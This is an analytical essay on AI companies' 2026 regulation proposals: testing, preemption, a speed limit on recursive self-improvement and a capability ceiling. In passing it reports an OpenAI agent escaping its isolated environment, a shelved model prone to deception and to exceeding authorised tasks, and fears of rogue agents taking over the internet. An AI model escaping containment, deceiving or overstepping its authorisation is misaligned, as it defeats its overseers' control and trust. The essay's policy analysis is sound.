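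Pressure from investors and competitors fits those dates better. In 2023 OpenAI had a clear lead, which a licensing requirement might even have protected. By 2025 it had strong rivals and had promised, with its partners, to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, so any delay would be very expensive. Anthropic was under similar pressure and had less money, yet its chief retreated less from his earlier requests. Competition can explain why both men asked for less, but not why one retreated further than the other.

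The remaining possibility is that Altman's first request placed no immediate burden on him. He asked for a licence that would apply to a later model, at a threshold to be decided, from an agency that Congress was not about to create. He could have been sincere without ever considering what he would do when regulation began to constrain his company. This explains how he could recommend licensing in Washington and talk of leaving Europe in the same month, which a new president or new evidence cannot explain. Together with competition, it is the best account of his record.

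It fits Amodei less well, because he volunteered that his tests might slow the whole industry, including his own company. Politics probably mattered more to him. Anthropic has said that Washington's turn towards growth was one reason it revised its safety policy, and a national transparency law was about the most anyone could hope for from Congress in 2025. But the same president was in office when Amodei called for binding regulation after Mythos. He does seem to have responded to new evidence then, by supporting a rule that could keep his own products off the market.

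## The 2026 calls for limits on AI development

Between 2 June and 14 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*) points out that all three wanted outsiders to test the most capable models before release and preferred American leadership to a patchwork of state or national rules. Constantin also says all three wanted a body that could restrict access to dangerous models. This overstates OpenAI's plan, under which evaluators could only make recommendations.

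| | OpenAI | Amodei and Anthropic | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A government agency, or private testers the government authorises and inspects | A standards body that industry funds and the US government oversees |
| When tests become compulsory | Once the Center has enough staff and equipment | From the start | After a voluntary period |
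| Who can block a release | Nobody | The government | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass to enter the US market |
| What happens to state law | Congress overrides state laws on the same risks | States keep their laws unless Congress passes one at least as strong as Anthropic's plan | One American-led system, with no known rule for existing state laws |

OpenAI calls its approach to the states "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the common parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into a federal law, add testing by the Center, and then use preemption to stop states from regulating the same risks. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology objects to the timing. Congress could preempt the state laws in a day, but the Center would need years to develop its tests, so for a while developers might face neither state rules nor federal tests. Legislators could avoid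 the gap by delaying preemption until the Center is ready.

Anthropic (2026) would let a federal law override state law only on the specific functions it covered, such as testing for catastrophic risks. A company that obeyed the federal rules could still be sued under state law. OpenAI also rejects blanket protection from liability, but it does not say how careful a developer would have to be to avoid paying damages.

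Khan also worries about who would write the tests. OpenAI wants the Center to work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. Whoever designs those measures decides what counts as dangerous, so if the companies do most of the designing, they could have more influence over the law than the legislators who pass it.

### An aviation agency for AI

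Anthropic's rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no products, which SB 53's revenue test excludes.

A covered developer would test its model for Amodei's four risks and publish a summary of the results, along with regular reports on the dangers of its work as a whole. At least one qualified outsider would publish a review of both. The developer would also have to protect its weights and training computers against spying, including by its own staff, and report accidents promptly. The government could block or reverse a release only because of the same four risks.

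Anthropic wants penalties to be based on a company's worldwide revenue and to rise with each repeat violation. Its summary gives no percentage, but for a company with $50 billion in revenue, even a 1% penalty would be $500 million, or 500 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

Amodei concluded from Mythos's abilities that transparency laws were no longer enough. The AI model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and such laws would have let a less careful developer sell a model with the same abilities. He expected biological dangers to follow, and perhaps a serious loss of control over AI soon after.

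The comparison with aviation is weakest on testing. Aircraft inspectors have a century of crashes to learn from, but nobody has an accepted way to measure half the risks on Amodei's list, namely loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement. An agency that cannot measure a risk has to guess, and it could do serious harm by overestimating or underestimating it. Anthropic partly concedes this by suggesting that officials could start with lighter powers and add to them as testing improves. They could begin with the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, where testers have more experience.

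### The June order

President Trump had taken a smaller step at the start of June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a voluntary review in which developers could show officials a model before release. OpenAI called the order an important step forward and Amodei called it an incremental one, though both wanted mandatory testing.

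The administration restricted access to Anthropic's most powerful models on 12 June, a day or two after Amodei's essay. The Commerce Department told the company to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The timing does not prove that the department was reacting to the essay.

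### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. He wanted companies to keep training models but improve them slowly enough for safety work and outside checks to keep up. He thought the 2023 pause letter had made little sense, because models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought researchers could use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the danger.

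Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and progress had sped up drastically since the summer. Second, several companies had safety incidents that summer in which models did things their developers had not intended. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, or by September 2027 at the latest, a more capable group of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

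His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other is complying.

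Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of everyone else.

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and that Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction. Agreeing in principle did not oblige any of them to slow down. Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Trump rejected a slowdown, and on 14 September the Associated Press quoted him calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

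The political scientist David Karpf criticized the plan from the opposite side. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but did not want the industry to police itself. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish the bank.

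He is right that a METR evaluator cannot fine anybody. But access would let evaluators see whether these companies follow their own policies, which no outside assessor has been able to do. A government would need the same information before it could punish a breach.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It listed four voluntary steps and set no penalty for ignoring them. Amodei later noted that the accord encouraged measures similar to his embedded evaluators across the industry. The White House had also begun setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small start on the third step Amodei had proposed.

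In October the White House called incident reporting "not optional", although the accord was voluntary. Officials could enforce reporting without a new law, for instance by refusing to buy from a company that hid an accident. That would rely on another loosely defined power, much like the one the Commerce Department used in June, and would have little effect on a developer that sells nothing to the government. By 2 December, VandeHei and Allen had found no new laws and no real enforcement.

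### A speed limit and a ceiling

Amodei published his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. It outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive people of its benefits.

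Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The law would therefore cover dangerous models that never go on sale. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training as well as releases. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wanted any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas.

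The speed limit is the newest part. According to VandeHei and Allen, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, which applies to any model that advances the frontier. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company normally needs four months to get from one model to the next. With a wait of W months after each model, the number of models it can build in a year is:

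12 / (4 + W)

| Wait after each model | Months per model | Models per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 60 days | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 90 days | 7.0 | 1.7 |

Anthropic's voluntary wait would slow such a company by about a tenth, and the proposed legal wait would slow it by between a third and two-fifths. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait, and smaller still if the newest model were only slightly better at research than the previous one.

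Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman supported building smarter AI but proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

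They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. Its score is:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model's perplexity is 4 if it gives every correct token a one-in-four chance and 2 if it gives each a one-in-two chance, so a lower score is better. Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, so companies could tell when they were approaching a limit. But they would have to test on the same text and keep it out of their training data, or a model could score well by having memorised it. Perplexity also doesn't measure how much more a model can do with software tools or extra computing time per answer, so two models with the same score might not be equally dangerous.

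The memo also has larger gaps. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check that companies complied with it, or what would happen to any that broke it. They had been more specific in May 2023, when they and Sutskever suggested that an international inspection agency might enforce a yearly limit on progress.

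Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed a call the same day by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The day before, his company had attributed Gemini's recent leap in ability to self-improvement. That week Suleyman told Axios there was "no path forward without regulation".

### What the companies gave up

| Company | What it gave up | What went ahead |
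|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks of some reinforcement learning in August; training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October; the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November |
| Anthropic | At least six weeks' work on its next model; some product launches; the work of over 100 staff now moving to safety and security | Preparations for its stock-market listing |
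| Google DeepMind | Nothing comparable is known | Four new models in the seven weeks to 18 November |
| SpaceXAI | Nothing comparable is known | Grok 4.7, nine days after Musk backed Amodei |

OpenAI paused training in September because one of its agents had escaped its isolated environment. Altman and Brockman said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it probably did. But any company would have had to find out how the agent escaped before resuming, so the pause is better evidence of competence than of a willingness to slow down on principle.

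OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a little more impressive. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters carried on 28 September, the model was more prone to deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. Customers would not want such a model either, but OpenAI could have released it and patched it later, as software companies often do.

Anthropic's delay is the best evidence of the three because no accident forced Amodei to make the decision. The company postponed pretraining from November to January to better protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's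 lead was three months, a six-week delay used up nearly half of it.

He may also have been responding to his own employees. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their strongest internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. A delay sets a company back just as much whether the chief executive or his staff proposed it, but if the staff did, it is weaker evidence of what he would do without them.

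Karpf complained in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. A delay would not have made any model safer, and the money could pay for safety research as well as faster development. The listing may still make restraint harder. Musk told the governors in 2017 that shareholders would ask why a rival was moving faster, and Anthropic is about to gain many shareholders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, has never had to deal with public investors.

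### Asking a government that says no

A company risks little by asking for a strict law if it expects the government to refuse. Suppose the law would cost the company $10 billion in delayed sales. Asking for it costs the company an average of $100 million if the request raises the chance that Congress passes the law by one percentage point, and $2 billion if it raises the chance by 20 points. The company gets a reputation for responsibility either way.

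In September, Trump was opposed and his party controlled Congress, so by this measure the request carried almost no risk. It was riskier by 30 November, because the Democrats had won both houses and calls for new restrictions were growing. Trump can still veto a bill, but a company that wanted only the reputation would have had good reason to become vaguer after the election. Amodei became more specific. Altman did not, but he went further than before in accepting that superintelligence should have a ceiling.

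Asking for limits is also risky when the government is hostile. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, and it needed the Commerce Department's permission to sell its best models abroad. Keeping quiet could have avoided irritating the administration. OpenAI had less to fear because it had not been in a comparable fight with the Pentagon.

### Wanting a rule for everyone

In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) joked about the head of a leading AI company worrying about the speed of AI: "If only there was someone who could do something about it."

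The joke is a little unfair. A fisherman can consistently want a quota on cod and keep fishing until there is one, because others will catch any fish he leaves. OpenAI itself makes this argument, saying that cautious companies need shared rules so that others do not overtake them.

But the argument excuses a company only from delays that would make it lose its position. A company with a two-month lead could wait 14 days after each of its next four models and still be ahead, even if its rival never waited, but a single 90-day wait would put it behind. Amodei can therefore consistently adopt the 14-day wait on his own and ask for a law requiring the 90-day one. The argument gives companies no reason to skimp on quick precautions or to fight a bill that would also bind their rivals.

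A company that fears only its rivals could also promise to slow down as soon as they did, but competition law makes such a promise risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a conference call with investors to invite its main competitor to end a price war. Offering to delay AI models for safety is a better motive, but it would still worry a lawyer. Amodei acknowledges the problem when he asks for government support for his second step. Leaders who cite the same obstacle should ask Congress to remove it.

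### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's November plan as obvious "regulatory capture". By then Anthropic had partly met his September dare by delaying its next model without being ordered to. His argument about costs still needs an answer. He thinks large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

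In a hypothetical case where each assessment costs $5 million, a laboratory that releases two models a year would pay $10 million, while a software company that adapts 100 small models for its customers would pay $500 million. Sacks would be right about a law that had this effect.

The thresholds in Anthropic's June plan would exempt nearly all such companies, because few earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion developing it. But if a large company adapts another developer's open-weight model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, legislators would have to decide whether to count that original training. They could answer most of Sacks's objection by counting only the computation the company adds.

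VandeHei and Allen mention a different reply, that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if anyone can download them and strip out their safeguards. This is a problem for Amodei because the exemption that protects start-ups from his law would also cover some of those models. He can defend the exemption by arguing that the largest models are the most dangerous, provided officials keep the threshold up to date.

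The charge also fits some parts of the 2026 proposals better than others. Compulsory audits would give Anthropic an advantage over a smaller rival just above the threshold. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would do the opposite, holding back the leaders while everyone else caught up.

### The six tests in 2026

The timing of these leaders' calls reflects better on them than it did in 2025. Altman and Amodei asked for strict rules in 2023 and then retreated. They returned to the subject when their companies were worth far more and delay would cost them more, and after evidence that also worried many people outside the industry. Hassabis has been more consistent. He argued in 2023 that governments had to start work long before superintelligence was close, and his July plan followed from that argument.

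Amodei's rules would bind his own company, Anthropic, immediately. Anthropic said in November that AI was already speeding up its research enough to meet the company's own threshold for a dramatic effect, so the speed limit would apply to its current work. Hassabis's tests would become mandatory for Google only after the voluntary period, and Altman and Brockman's ceiling would not restrict any company until it was set.

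No known leak shows any of the three companies privately lobbying against its 2026 plan, and OpenAI's preference for preemption is public. However, Brockman co-signed the November memo in the same year that he helped fund a campaign network for light regulation.

Anthropic's June plan is more specific than Amodei's November outline, which is itself more specific than the other later proposals. Congress will soon be able to compare them all with an actual bill. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes a draft by Obernolte and his Democratic colleague Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, which would require independent audits of frontier developers. It would also override state and local laws on how companies develop AI, but not laws on how people use it. Anthropic noted in June that no proposal in Congress gave the government enough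 power to stop a dangerous release. By that standard, Anthropic should oppose the draft's preemption clause unless legislators add that power.

None of the leaders says clearly in advance what would change his mind. Altman and Brockman came closest when they suggested that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does, but they did not propose a test for this. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in an interview released on 6 December, Altman called himself a natural accelerationist and described his support for a cap as a conclusion he reached with regret. He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people.

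One of Altman's interviewers was Ben Horowitz, who helps fund the campaign against strict AI rules, so Altman was not telling his audience what it wanted to hear. But he gave no figure for the cap. Amodei has promised to extend Anthropic's delay if its safety work does not satisfy him by January, but he has not said publicly what result would.
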